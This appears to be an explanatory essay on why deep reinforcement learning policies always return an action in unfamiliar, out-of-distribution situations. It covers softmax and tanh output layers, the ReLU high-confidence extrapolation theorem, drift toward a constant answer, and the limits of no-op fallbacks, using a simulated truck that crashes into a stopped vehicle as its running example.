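# Why deep reinforcement learning agents always return an action, even in unfamiliar situations

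## Policies, training distributions and unfamiliar situations

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained an agent to drive a simulated truck on a one-way highway where every other vehicle moved at 15 to 35 metres per second. They then put a stopped vehicle in the truck's path, a situation that had never occurred in training. The agent still issued a driving command at every step, and the truck braked too late to avoid a collision.

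The truck agent was trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error rather than from correct answers that a person supplies. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) lists navigating stratospheric balloons and controlling blood glucose among its applications. In much of this work, developers assume that the agent will operate in the same environment in which it trained. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS calls this a closed-world setting in *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022). The assumption holds for chess but not for driving on a road.

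### How an agent learns a policy

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the environment has a state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and chooses an action from a fixed set called the action space. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step.

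Video games make the difference between state and observation easy to see. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven Atari 2600 games. The state was the emulator's internal state, the observation was the screen image, the actions were the legal moves, and the reward was the change in score. A single screen omits information a player needs, such as which way a ball is travelling, so the researchers gave the network the last four frames together.

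A policy is the rule that turns the agent's current input into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning this rule is a neural network, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86 when γ is 0.99.

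There are two common ways to find such a policy. A value-based agent learns Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the agent takes a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The training algorithm now has a slightly better estimate of Q(s, a), namely r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. It moves the old estimate towards this new one. Over millions of steps, these updates pass information about late rewards back to the early actions that led to them. To act, the agent computes a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest. During training it also picks some actions at random, so that it tries actions its current estimates rank low. The Atari agents began by choosing every action at random and reduced the share of random actions to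 one in ten over the first million frames.

A policy-gradient agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. OpenAI's teaching page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains that training raises the probability of actions that lead to higher return and lowers the probability of those that lead to lower return. This suits tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle, where the agent cannot list and compare every option. Actor-critic methods combine this approach with value learning, using one network for the policy and another to learn value estimates that make the policy's training steadier.

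An agent is trained "end to end" when a single network leads from input to action and training shapes all of it. Older driving systems relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand for particular situations. The Atari network went from pixels to Q-values without any visual features designed by a person, so it could learn whatever features helped it tell good moves from bad. The truck agent received a prepared list of positions and speeds instead of camera images, but it also learned how to choose among driving commands. In a system with a hand-written stage, a programmer would naturally put a rule there such as "if the object fits no known category, slow down", but an end-to-end agent has no place for such a rule unless someone builds one.

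Once the agent performs well enough, its developers usually freeze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and deploy the agent. Haider and colleagues treat this as the standard case. After that, the agent's rule for choosing actions stays the same, however many times it meets the same unfamiliar situation.

### The training distribution

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data by acting, whereas an image classifier learns from data that someone collected before training started. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the highest-valued action is to move left, most of the training samples will come from the left-hand side, and if the highest-valued action then changes to moving right, the samples will shift to the right as well. They reduced this effect by storing the agent's last million steps and drawing training samples from them at random.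 This averages the data over many past versions of the policy, but all of it still comes from the agent's own actions.

The training distribution is the range of situations the agent encountered in training and how often each occurred. It depends on both the environment the designers built and the agent's own behaviour, and either can leave gaps. The highway simulator never produced a stationary car, so the agent could not have encountered one there however long it trained. An environment can also allow a situation that the agent rarely sees because it has learned to avoid it. For example, an agent that learns early to keep its distance will collect few examples of what to do two metres from another vehicle's bumper.

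The agent continues to observe and act after deployment. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each action shapes the next state and, through it, all later observations and actions. An odd action in an unfamiliar state can therefore lead to an even less familiar state, where the agent uses the same frozen policy to choose its next action.

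### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers call a situation unlike the training distribution out-of-distribution, or OOD. They have not settled how different it must be, and Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, criticise earlier work for never reaching a consensus. The strictest definition that Haider and colleagues consider treats everything the agent did not directly encounter as unknown. This appeals to safety engineers because the agent's behaviour in the remaining situations is already on record. But it rules out any generalisation, and when the inputs are continuous measurements, nearly every state would count as unknown.

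Looser definitions need a measure of similarity, and the obvious one, distance between lists of numbers, fails easily. Haider and colleagues illustrate this with paths through a space of states. A path with the same shape as the training paths, but shifted sideways, can score as less similar to them than a nearby path with an entirely different shape. Prashant and colleagues instead define a transition from one state to the next as OOD if its probability differs between training and deployment. This definition is more precise, but it still makes unfamiliarity a matter of degree, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

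Haider and colleagues give three reasons a situation may be unfamiliar to an agent. First, the world may have changed since training or contain something the training environment left out. Second, the agent may have explored the relevant part of an unchanged world rarely or never. Third, it may have encountered the situation often enough but learned too little, because its network was too small or because later training overwrote what it had learned earlier. Developers could in principle detect poor exploration and poor learning before deployment by testing more thoroughly in the training environment, but such tests cannot reveal how the world differs from that environment.

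The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) does not fit well for situations the agent failed to learn from. If the agent visited a situation many times during training but learned nothing useful, the situation is still inside the training distribution, and a monitor that compares new inputs with the training data will classify it as normal.

An unfamiliar situation can differ from training in what the agent observes or in how the environment responds to its actions. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call a change in the observations alone a sensory anomaly and a change in the environment's dynamics a semantic anomaly. Dirt on a camera lens is a sensory anomaly, and a change in gravity is a semantic one. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on a faster detection method, uses the same distinction. For cars, the review *Out-of-Distribution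 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the switch from day to night as an example of changed observations and different tyre friction as an example of changed dynamics.

If a robot arm with a camera has learned to pick up a box, replacing the box with a sphere makes the observation unfamiliar immediately. If the replacement is a box that looks the same but weighs twenty times as much, the camera image stays familiar until the gripper tries to lift it. Real cases often don't fit these labels neatly. A sphere also rolls, so it changes the dynamics as well as the view, and when Haider and colleagues tested both objects on a simulated arm, they classed both as semantic.

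The heavy box is also difficult because the agent's observation may not include its weight. This omission does no harm while every box in training weighs the same, but once the weight varies, the agent lacks information it needs. A policy with memory could in principle infer the weight from how the box responds to a gentle pull. However, Murphy notes that such policies typically do not plan actions to gather information, because they have no explicit notion of uncertainty. The behaviour can still emerge when an agent trains across many varied tasks.

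A combination of state and action can also be unfamiliar to an agent even when the physics stays the same. If a truck strays from the highway into an empty car park, the same physical laws apply, and each metre of its movement is easy to predict. Mittag and colleagues single out this case because detectors that flag only surprising transitions cannot detect it.

### Unfamiliar does not mean mishandled

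An agent can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation, because neural networks do generalise. Fraunhofer IKS describes the assumption that "everything new is dangerous" as workable but limiting. In the institute's example, a robot has learned to stack cubes. A bigger cube and a sphere both look new to it, but it can handle the cube and not the sphere.

An agent does not always fail in an unfamiliar situation, and people cannot reliably predict when it will from how similar the situation seems to training. In 2024 experiments by Haider and colleagues, a robot arm trained to carry a box to a target succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts under its training conditions. With a heavy box it succeeded in 82, though it also dropped the box from a height in 30 attempts. It succeeded in 56 with a sphere and in only 14 with a box twice as large in each dimension. The larger box lowered the success rate most,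 even though it looks like a milder change than the sphere.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be uncertain even in familiar situations, because some outcomes depend on chance. More data would not reduce this aleatoric uncertainty. It would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience.

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a later paper from the researchers behind the truck experiment, examines both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in driving. The aleatoric example is an intersection with a blocked view, where a car sometimes comes out of the hidden side road. After a million approaches, an agent may know the exact odds of a car appearing and still be unable to tell whether one will appear this time. (The hidden car is either there or not, so its presence is random only relative to what the agent's sensors can detect.) An agent trained on a one-way highway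 faces epistemic uncertainty when it meets oncoming traffic. Nothing in its training is relevant to how it should respond, and practice on two-way roads would provide the missing experience.

The difference affects what "I don't know" should mean. The agent has plenty of experience with the blind crossing, and training can teach it the sensible response of slowing down. It has no such experience of facing oncoming traffic. Prashant and colleagues count high uncertainty of either kind as a form of OOD, but this puts a blind crossing the agent has practised thoroughly in the same class as a road it has never driven.

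Epistemic uncertainty, at least as an agent can measure it, is also an imperfect marker of unfamiliarity. If the dynamics change but the observations do not, an estimate that depends only on the observation will stay low, as it would for the twenty-fold box, which looks the same as the earlier boxes.

### The argument

Hoel and colleagues call it a fundamental problem that agents of this type output a decision whatever situation they face, with no information on whether they have experienced anything similar. Haider and colleagues write that such systems "fail silently". Behind both remarks is an argument that it is dangerous to let an end-to-end agent act on its own outside the conditions of its training. The argument has four premises and needs all of them. If the agent's outputs gave a dependable warning, for instance, a person or a simpler controller could take over, and if the agent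 could always recover from a mistake, the warning could come late. The premises are these:

1. A trained policy returns an action for every input it can receive, including inputs unlike anything in its training.
2. Far from the training data, the agent's experience does not determine which action that will be.
3. The agent's outputs do not reliably show that the situation is unfamiliar.
4. In some control tasks, nothing the agent does afterwards can undo a wrong action.

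## Why a trained policy has an action for every input

A policy trained with deep reinforcement learning returns an action for every input because the last layer of its network has no output for refusing, and ordinary training doesn't add one. Hoel and colleagues write that driving agents trained this way "will always output a decision", and Haider and colleagues describe plain reinforcement learning algorithms as built to "return an output, no matter which inputs they receive".

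### From numbers to an action

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations work on any list of real numbers of the right length. A camera image of random static therefore passes through the network just as a clear view of a road does, and the output layer turns the result into an action.

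When the agent has a short list of actions, a policy-gradient agent usually ends in a softmax. The network computes one raw score, or logit, for each action, and the softmax converts the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a driving agent can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and its logits for some input are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax exponentiates these to get about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, then divides each by their sum, about 9.41. This gives probabilities of about 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, and the agent draws one of the three actions according to these probabilities. Now suppose an image of static produces three logits of zero. Each action then has a probability of one third, and the agent still draws one. Logits of −50 for all three actions would give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between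 logits. The probabilities of the three actions always add up to 1, so there is no probability left for declining to act.

A value-based agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Hoel and colleagues' truck agent had ten actions: nine combinations of speed change and lane choice, plus hard braking. One of the ten Q-values is always the highest, unless there is a tie, which a rule can break. If the network gave one action a Q-value of −9 and the other nine −10, the agent would take the action valued at −9, even though the penalty for a collision was 10 and every option therefore looked disastrous.

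For continuous commands such as a motor's thrust, *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) names a Gaussian distribution with "tanh squashing" as the most common choice, and *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) gives the construction. The network outputs the mean μ and the logarithm of the standard deviation σ of a bell curve. The agent draws a number u from that curve and applies the tanh function, which maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1:

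u ~ N(μ, σ²), a = tanh(u)

Software then scales a to the physical range of the motor, and the motor receives a command within that range however extreme u is. A u of 0 gives a command in the middle of the range, and a u of 5 gives an a of 0.9999, which is practically full power. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) points out that when μ is large, the action is essentially equal to its limit.

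In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a comparison of controllers for an underwater robot, all five reinforcement learning algorithms use tanh to bound their thruster commands. Tanh keeps the commands within the allowed range while preserving the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to determine which way to adjust the weights. Cutting off excessive values at a hard limit would also keep the commands in range, but samples beyond the limit would then provide no gradient.

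A policy can still fail to return an action if its input has the wrong length or a broken sensor sends something that is not a number. Both are formatting faults, but the data describing the stopped vehicle on the truck's highway was a correctly formatted list of positions and speeds.

Researchers can design a policy to tend towards equal probabilities in unfamiliar states, which may suggest uncertainty, but the policy still selects an action. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, built one for simulated robots that learn first from expert demonstrations and then by trial and error. They describe the behaviour of a standard network outside its data as "undefined", meaning that nobody has specified it, although the network still returns a number. Their own network has a final layer whose predictions return to a broad, preset spread of actions as the state becomes less like the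 demonstrations. This helps during training because the robot tries varied movements instead of repeating a bad guess. In an unfamiliar state, however, the robot still draws a command almost at random and carries it out. The spread of the probabilities could serve as a warning, but only if other software reads it and intervenes.

### Why training does not add a refusal

Researchers usually model the loop of states, actions and rewards as a Markov decision process, with a set of states S and a set of actions A. Haider and colleagues write the policy as a function π: S → A, which by definition assigns an action to every state. The process also needs an action to continue, because the next state depends on both the current state and the action. In a simulator the agent has no time limit for choosing one, and Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finding the Time to Think* that the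 environment in standard reinforcement learning "waits indefinitely for the agent's decision".

A designer could add "decline" to the set of actions, but it would be one more action with its own Q-value, and the agent would choose it whenever that value was the highest. At every step, the truck agent earned a reward that encouraged it to drive fast. It lost 10 points for a collision, 10 for driving too close to another vehicle or forcing one to brake hard, and 1 for starting a lane change. The reward function gave it nothing for handing over control. If declining had ended the episode with a reward of zero, the agent would have learned to avoid it wherever driving on was worth more, which was nearly everywhere in training. A large reward for declining would have taught it to stop driving. Choosing the size of this reward is a central problem for methods that train agents, including language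 models, to abstain.

Even with a well-chosen reward, a "decline" action would be limited by the training data. A Q-network's training error is the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its updated estimate, averaged over steps that the agent actually took. A state that never occurred contributes nothing to that average, so the network can output anything there without increasing the error. Training still changes the outputs for such states, because all states share the same weights, but the error doesn't measure whether those outputs are accurate. This is as true of the Q-value for declining as of the Q-value for braking. The agent would learn when to decline in the situations it had met, and it would extrapolate in others.

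Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested a related type of system, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. These policies learn by copying demonstrations, not from reward, but every training example still pairs an input with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The researchers gave six such policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, 200 times each, and the arm moved in all 1,200 episodes. Five of the six policies completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of their episodes.

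They then tried to teach one policy to hold still. In 15% of its training samples, they replaced the instruction with a blank, a vague sentence or random letters, and made "do not move" the correct response. Three versions trained this way completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, although in two of them the arm often drifted by more than five centimetres. But when the instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, none of the three versions ever held still, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to hold still for text that resembled the replacements used in training, and an instruction about a missing object resembled a normal instruction.

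These tests gave unfamiliar instructions in a normal kitchen, so the percentages do not apply to a truck facing a stopped car. The result does support the point about unvisited states, because examples of holding still changed the policy's behaviour mainly on inputs that resembled those examples.

### Doing nothing is still an action

Many action sets contain a no-op, but the agent chooses it as it would any other action, because it has the highest Q-value, and not as a way of refusing to decide. For the truck, the no-op is to keep the same speed and stay in lane. At its top speed of 25 metres per second, the 16-metre truck travels another 25 metres during each one-second no-op. The no-op will often have the highest Q-value on a clear, familiar stretch of road, so an operator who sees the truck hold its speed cannot tell whether the agent has plenty of relevant experience or none.

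Commanding a walking robot to do nothing (a no-op) can cause an accident. Industrial robot arms often have safety brakes that stop the joints. According to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, braking a humanoid's joints this way would make it fall over uncontrollably, because it stays upright only by constant adjustment. *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article in Machine Design, similarly reports that cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe but makes a humanoid fall. The international standards body ISO has a separate draft standard for robots whose stability depends on active control. Haider and colleagues consider a no-op an adequate fallback in some applications but expect others to need something more sophisticated.

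Holding the last command is not always safe either. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares two rules for what a machine should do when a command is lost on its way to the motor: set the command to zero or repeat the previous one. It finds that neither is better in general, even for very simple systems. Suppose an aircraft is rolling into a turn when the commands stop. Holding the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll) in position keeps the aircraft rolling, while returning them to the centre leaves it banked and turning. Which is safer depends on the aircraft's height, its angle and how long the commands are missing, none of which the engineer could know when choosing the rule.

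A controller that misses its deadline briefly produces no new action, but the machine still needs an instruction. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) explains that engineers must choose whether to stop the late calculation or let it continue, and whether the motor should meanwhile hold its previous value or go to zero. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) adds a preset default behaviour to the Markov decision process for the same purpose. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) uses a "null" action when the agent has not finished reasoning, and the environment advances anyway.

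All these defaults respond to a late action, and lateness has little to do with whether the input is unfamiliar. A standard network performs the same number of operations on every input, so it takes about as long to process an image of static as one of a familiar road. Riemer and colleagues note that policies whose computing time varies with the state are relatively uncommon. Language models that reason at length before acting are an exception. A long delay from one of them may be a sign of a hard problem, but a busy processor can cause the same delay.

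The agent therefore needs an output that it produces because it lacks relevant experience, and that a person or another program can recognise as having that cause. No-ops, repeated commands and missed deadlines are ways of being passive, but they lack this connection to missing experience.

### Agents that can write "I don't know"

Language-model agents are the hardest case for the premise that an agent always returns an action. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) fits such a model into the usual framework by treating the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words, as the actions and the final softmax as the policy. The model draws a token at every step, so in the narrow sense it always acts. But it can also produce "I don't know", which is a short sequence of ordinary tokens, whereas the truck agent cannot express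 doubt with any of its ten driving commands.

Developers often remove this option when they connect a language model to a robot. The model in *RT-2* (2023) can answer questions about images in ordinary language, but when it controls the robot, its designers allow it to output only valid action tokens. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar restriction. Its model writes each movement as a row of numbers, and before each softmax the software sets the logit of every token that would break the format to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the permitted tokens share all the probability.

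Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a word that begins an admission of doubt, 0.06 to a plus sign and 0.04 to a minus sign. If the format permits only the two signs, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot receives a movement command. The restriction is sensible because a motor controller cannot execute a sentence. Yi and colleagues' format does include a field for reporting that the task is complete, but that field does not help when the model cannot determine how to start the task.

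Some robots use a language model for planning, and it can answer in full sentences. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave such planners 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as fetching a rubber duck that is not in the room or putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Better prompting raised its rate to 93.6%.

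The improvement shows that the planner could often refuse correctly but did not do so by default. The abstention rate on bad instructions does not measure how often the same prompt would make a planner refuse good ones. Most of the faults were also visible in the picture or the wording, so the test measured whether a model detects a flawed request more than whether it detects that a situation is outside its experience. Language-model agents can therefore refuse, unless a developer has excluded refusals from their allowed outputs, but whether they do so in unfamiliar situations is a separate question.

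### The thermostat objection

Neural networks are not the only systems that always act. A thermostat also has an action for every input. If a faulty sensor reports −40 °C in a warm living room, the thermostat turns on the heating, and few people would call this a fundamental problem with thermostats. Having an action for every input does not, on its own, show that a system is dangerous.

Controllers differ importantly in how much people can establish about their limits before using them. A thermostat compares one number with one threshold, so its manufacturer can state that it works between, say, 0 and 50 °C, and an engineer can program it to switch off the heating when the reading falls outside that range. For some more complicated machines, engineers can use control theory and a mathematical model of how the machine moves to prove that a controller will respect a safety limit, either always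 or with a stated probability. Haider and colleagues report that such methods work only for problems with relatively few dimensions, and that most reinforcement learning methods encourage safe behaviour without guaranteeing it.

Hoel and colleagues point out that hand-written driving rules are hard to extend to everything that occurs on a road. But someone who reads the rules can see which situations the programmers had in mind.

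The truck's network has no such list. Its input is three numbers for the truck and four for each nearby vehicle, which makes 103 with 25 vehicles in range. Engineers could still document part of the valid input range. One of the four numbers for each vehicle is its speed minus the truck's, divided by 20 metres per second. When the truck travels at 25 metres per second, this number is −0.5 for a car moving at 15, the slowest desired speed in training, and −1.25 for a stopped vehicle. A simple check on this number could have detected the situation in which the truck crashed.

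Such checks treat each number separately, but an input is often unfamiliar because of how its numbers combine. A slow car ahead, a fast one behind and a third changing lanes may each be common in training but never occur together. Engineers cannot list all the combinations of 103 numbers, let alone those of the pixels in a camera image.

Haider and colleagues recommend that developers first specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the truck, this might be one-way highways with moving traffic. Operators could use the specification to see where not to use the agent, and developers could use it to justify a separate monitor for stationary vehicles. But the specification would still be based on what the developers intended and had tested by sampling, whereas the thermostat's stated range is based on knowing what the device does at every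 temperature within it. The same criticism applies to a large hand-written program insofar as its documentation no longer covers everything it does.

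## What determines the action far from the training data

A network with frozen weights has a definite output for every input, so something determines what a truck controlled by the network does in front of a stopped car. If the agent never met a stopped vehicle in training, its experience does not determine that action. Imagine two roads on which moving traffic behaves identically, but stopped vehicles always pull away when a truck approaches on one road and stay where they are on the other. An agent that never meets a stopped vehicle would collect the same data on both roads, and training would produce the same network, although the right action is different.

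Far from the training data, an agent's action can depend on the initial values of weights that training never changed. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) analyses controllers that multiply each number in the state by a weight and add up the results to get a command. Suppose a balancing machine's state consists of its position and its tilt, and the tilt is zero at every step of training. Policy-gradient training changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so the weight on the tilt keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the trained controller ignores tilt, and if it is 3, the controller reacts to tilt strongly, but both controllers earn the same return in training. The paper proves that such a controller can extrapolate only to starting states that are sums of scaled versions of states it met in training. The states met in training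 can include ones that the system's own motion led to, as well as those the agent started in.

Training a neural network shifts its outputs even for states the agent never visited, and researchers disagree about which way those outputs tend to move.

### Outputs that grow in a straight line

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of network becomes almost certain of one answer when its input moves far enough out. These networks use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. For any particular input, each unit is therefore either off or on. As long as the pattern of off and on units stays the same, the whole network amounts to one multiplication and one addition:

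f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the input, f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row for each action, and a is a list of offsets. V and a depend on the pattern. A network has a finite number of units and so a finite number of patterns, which divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. V and a are constant within each region, so f is piecewise affine.

In the proof, an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes linearly with α, and the one with the largest slope ends up above all the others by a gap that grows without limit.

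The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α and an action k whose softmax probability at αx is at least 1 − ε, and this probability tends to 1 as α grows. The exceptions are inputs in the rare directions where two different logits tie for the steepest slope. The assumption is needed because two identical rows would make two logits grow at the same rate, so neither action's probability could approach 1. Rows are identical, for example, if all the units in one layer are off throughout a region, which makes the output constant there. Hein and colleagues consider the assumption very weak for a normally trained network.

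Suppose a policy can either brake or accelerate, and the logit for accelerating exceeds the logit for braking by 2α. The softmax then gives accelerating a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2α)), which is 0.88 at α = 1 and above 0.99999999 at α = 10. The agent has no more evidence for accelerating at the second point than at the first. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only means that the same probability is reached at a larger α.

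The winning action, which the theorem does not identify, depends on the slopes in the outermost region, where the agent may have no data. Two networks could agree on every training input and still have different slopes there, so that one brakes and the other accelerates, each with near certainty.

Something similar can happen to continuous commands. If a ReLU network computes the mean μ of a motor command, μ also grows linearly far from the data, and the tanh function then pushes the command to its limit. A small error in slope can matter long before that. *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned policy with a reference policy at a training state, allowing for an error δ in the action there and an error ε in how fast the action changes. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the policy looks nearly perfect at the training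 state, but five units away the slope error alone can put the action off by 0.5, and any difference in curvature can add to that error.

Some networks, such as radial-basis networks, give every action nearly the same probability far from the training data. A radial-basis network compares the input with each training example, and each example's influence fades with distance. If the influence at distance d is exp(−d²), it is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Far from every example, all the logits approach zero, so the softmax output is nearly uniform. Hein and colleagues prove a bound on the distance required. With three actions, and example weights that differ by no more than 10 in total between any two actions, all three probabilities lie within 0.01 of one third once the input is more than 2.42 units from every example.

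They called obtaining such a guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Palenicek and colleagues applied a related idea to reinforcement learning in a robot policy they built in 2026. Its final layer uses stationary features, for which the similarity between two states depends only on the distance between them. The policy's return to a broad spread of actions still depends on how smooth those features are, and a network could in principle map an unfamiliar state close to a familiar one.

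### How far the theorem reaches

The ReLU theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and many real inputs can't; pixel values, for instance, usually lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images were no longer valid, but when the researchers clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. This finding is experimental, since the theorem does not cover the clipped images.

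Measurements such as speed and distance aren't capped at 1, but they don't grow without limit. In the truck's input, the stopped vehicle's relative speed was only 2.5 times that of a car at the slowest desired speed in training, and it was one number among many. A result about the limit along a ray doesn't establish what a network will do at that distance from the training data.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

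In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the opposite pattern. They trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, pictures of skin lesions and Amazon reviews, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data to varying degrees. For example, some networks trained on photographs were tested on sketches, and others were tested on blurred faces. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a separate, simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do this, the closer the main networks came to giving the same output for every input.

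The optimal constant solution is the answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is a probability of 0.1 for each. For a network that predicts a number and trains on squared error, it is the average of the training targets.

The weights in the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to a few combinations of features that were common and useful in training. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce other combinations, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Suppose a unit multiplies one feature by 1 and another by 0.01, then adds a bias (a fixed number learned in training) of 0.2. A familiar input with features of 5 and 0 gives 5.2. An unfamiliar input with features of 0 and 5 is just as large but gives 0.25, most of which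 is the bias.

The biases also happen to encode a sensible guess. Kang and colleagues computed what their networks would output if the features in a late layer were all zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They found that the signal shrinks in small networks for digits and in a much larger one for photographs. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that training can make each layer respond to little more than one direction, so features that point in other directions shrink. The final bias in that setting depends on the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. It matches the optimal constant solution if the classes are as common among those examples as in the whole dataset.

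The paper also reports exceptions to this pattern. Adversarial versions of handwritten digits, with pixel changes calculated to mislead the network, produced larger features than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant answer. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the pictures were blurred. When they contained impulse noise, which is scattered corrupted pixels, it instead predicted higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

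The wrinkles are the more worrying exception for an agent, because nobody designed that noise to mislead the network. Something in an unfamiliar scene can strongly activate a learned feature, and the output then depends on that feature rather than the bias. Kang and colleagues say they do not yet know when, or how far, anyone can rely on the drift.

### How both findings can be true

Both patterns can occur in one network, because Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns the size of the input, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed its content. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis limits inputs to a length of 1 and mainly uses ReLU networks without biases, in which doubling the input doubles the output. If an unfamiliar image gives two actions logits that differ by only 0.1 in such a network, their probabilities are about 0.525 and 0.475. Multiplying the image by 200 increases the difference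 to 20, which raises the first action's probability to almost 1.

Hein and colleagues' measurements partly fit this reading. On noise within the normal pixel range, the digit network's highest probability averaged 0.46, compared with 0.99 on real digits. For one of the photograph networks, the average was 0.83 on noise and 0.95 on real photographs. Confidence fell in both cases, though not to 0.1, which would be an even split among ten classes. But the same networks were almost always confident on noise that the researchers had multiplied and then cut back to the normal range, so keeping an input within that range does not determine whether confidence falls.

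If networks reliably drifted to the constant answer, the second premise would need rewording, because that answer is a summary of the agent's experience. Training data would then determine the action in unfamiliar situations, but the action would be the same in all of them.

The constant answer is usually cautious in classification, because it spreads the probability over many classes, but it may not be in control. Suppose a network learns to steer by squared error from drivers who avoided obstacles by turning left (−1) as often as right (+1). The average is 0, which is straight ahead. For a Q-network, the nearest equivalent is each action's average value over the training data. Suppose holding speed is worth 10 and braking is worth 8 in 95% of a truck's training states, while in the other 5% holding speed is worth −10 and braking is worth 5. The averages are 9.0 for holding speed and 7.85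 for braking, so a network that reverted to them would hold its speed in front of an unfamiliar obstacle. The averages lead to a cautious action only if the designers arrange the rewards that way, as Kang and colleagues did to make an image classifier decline unfamiliar pictures.

These averages also mean less in reinforcement learning than in classification. An agent that always held its speed would soon reach different states from those in the training data, so an action's average value is not the return from always taking it. The training data also change as the policy changes, so there is no fixed dataset to average over.

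The direct evidence for both patterns comes from supervised networks, which learn from correct answers. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning and policy-gradient agents to future work. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how three widely used algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) perform at different distances from their training distribution, in environments whose designers specified the optimal policy in advance. Separating the two explanations would also require recording whether the actions moved towards their limits or towards a constant. Research on Q-values comes closest to such a test.

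### Why the maximum favours untried actions

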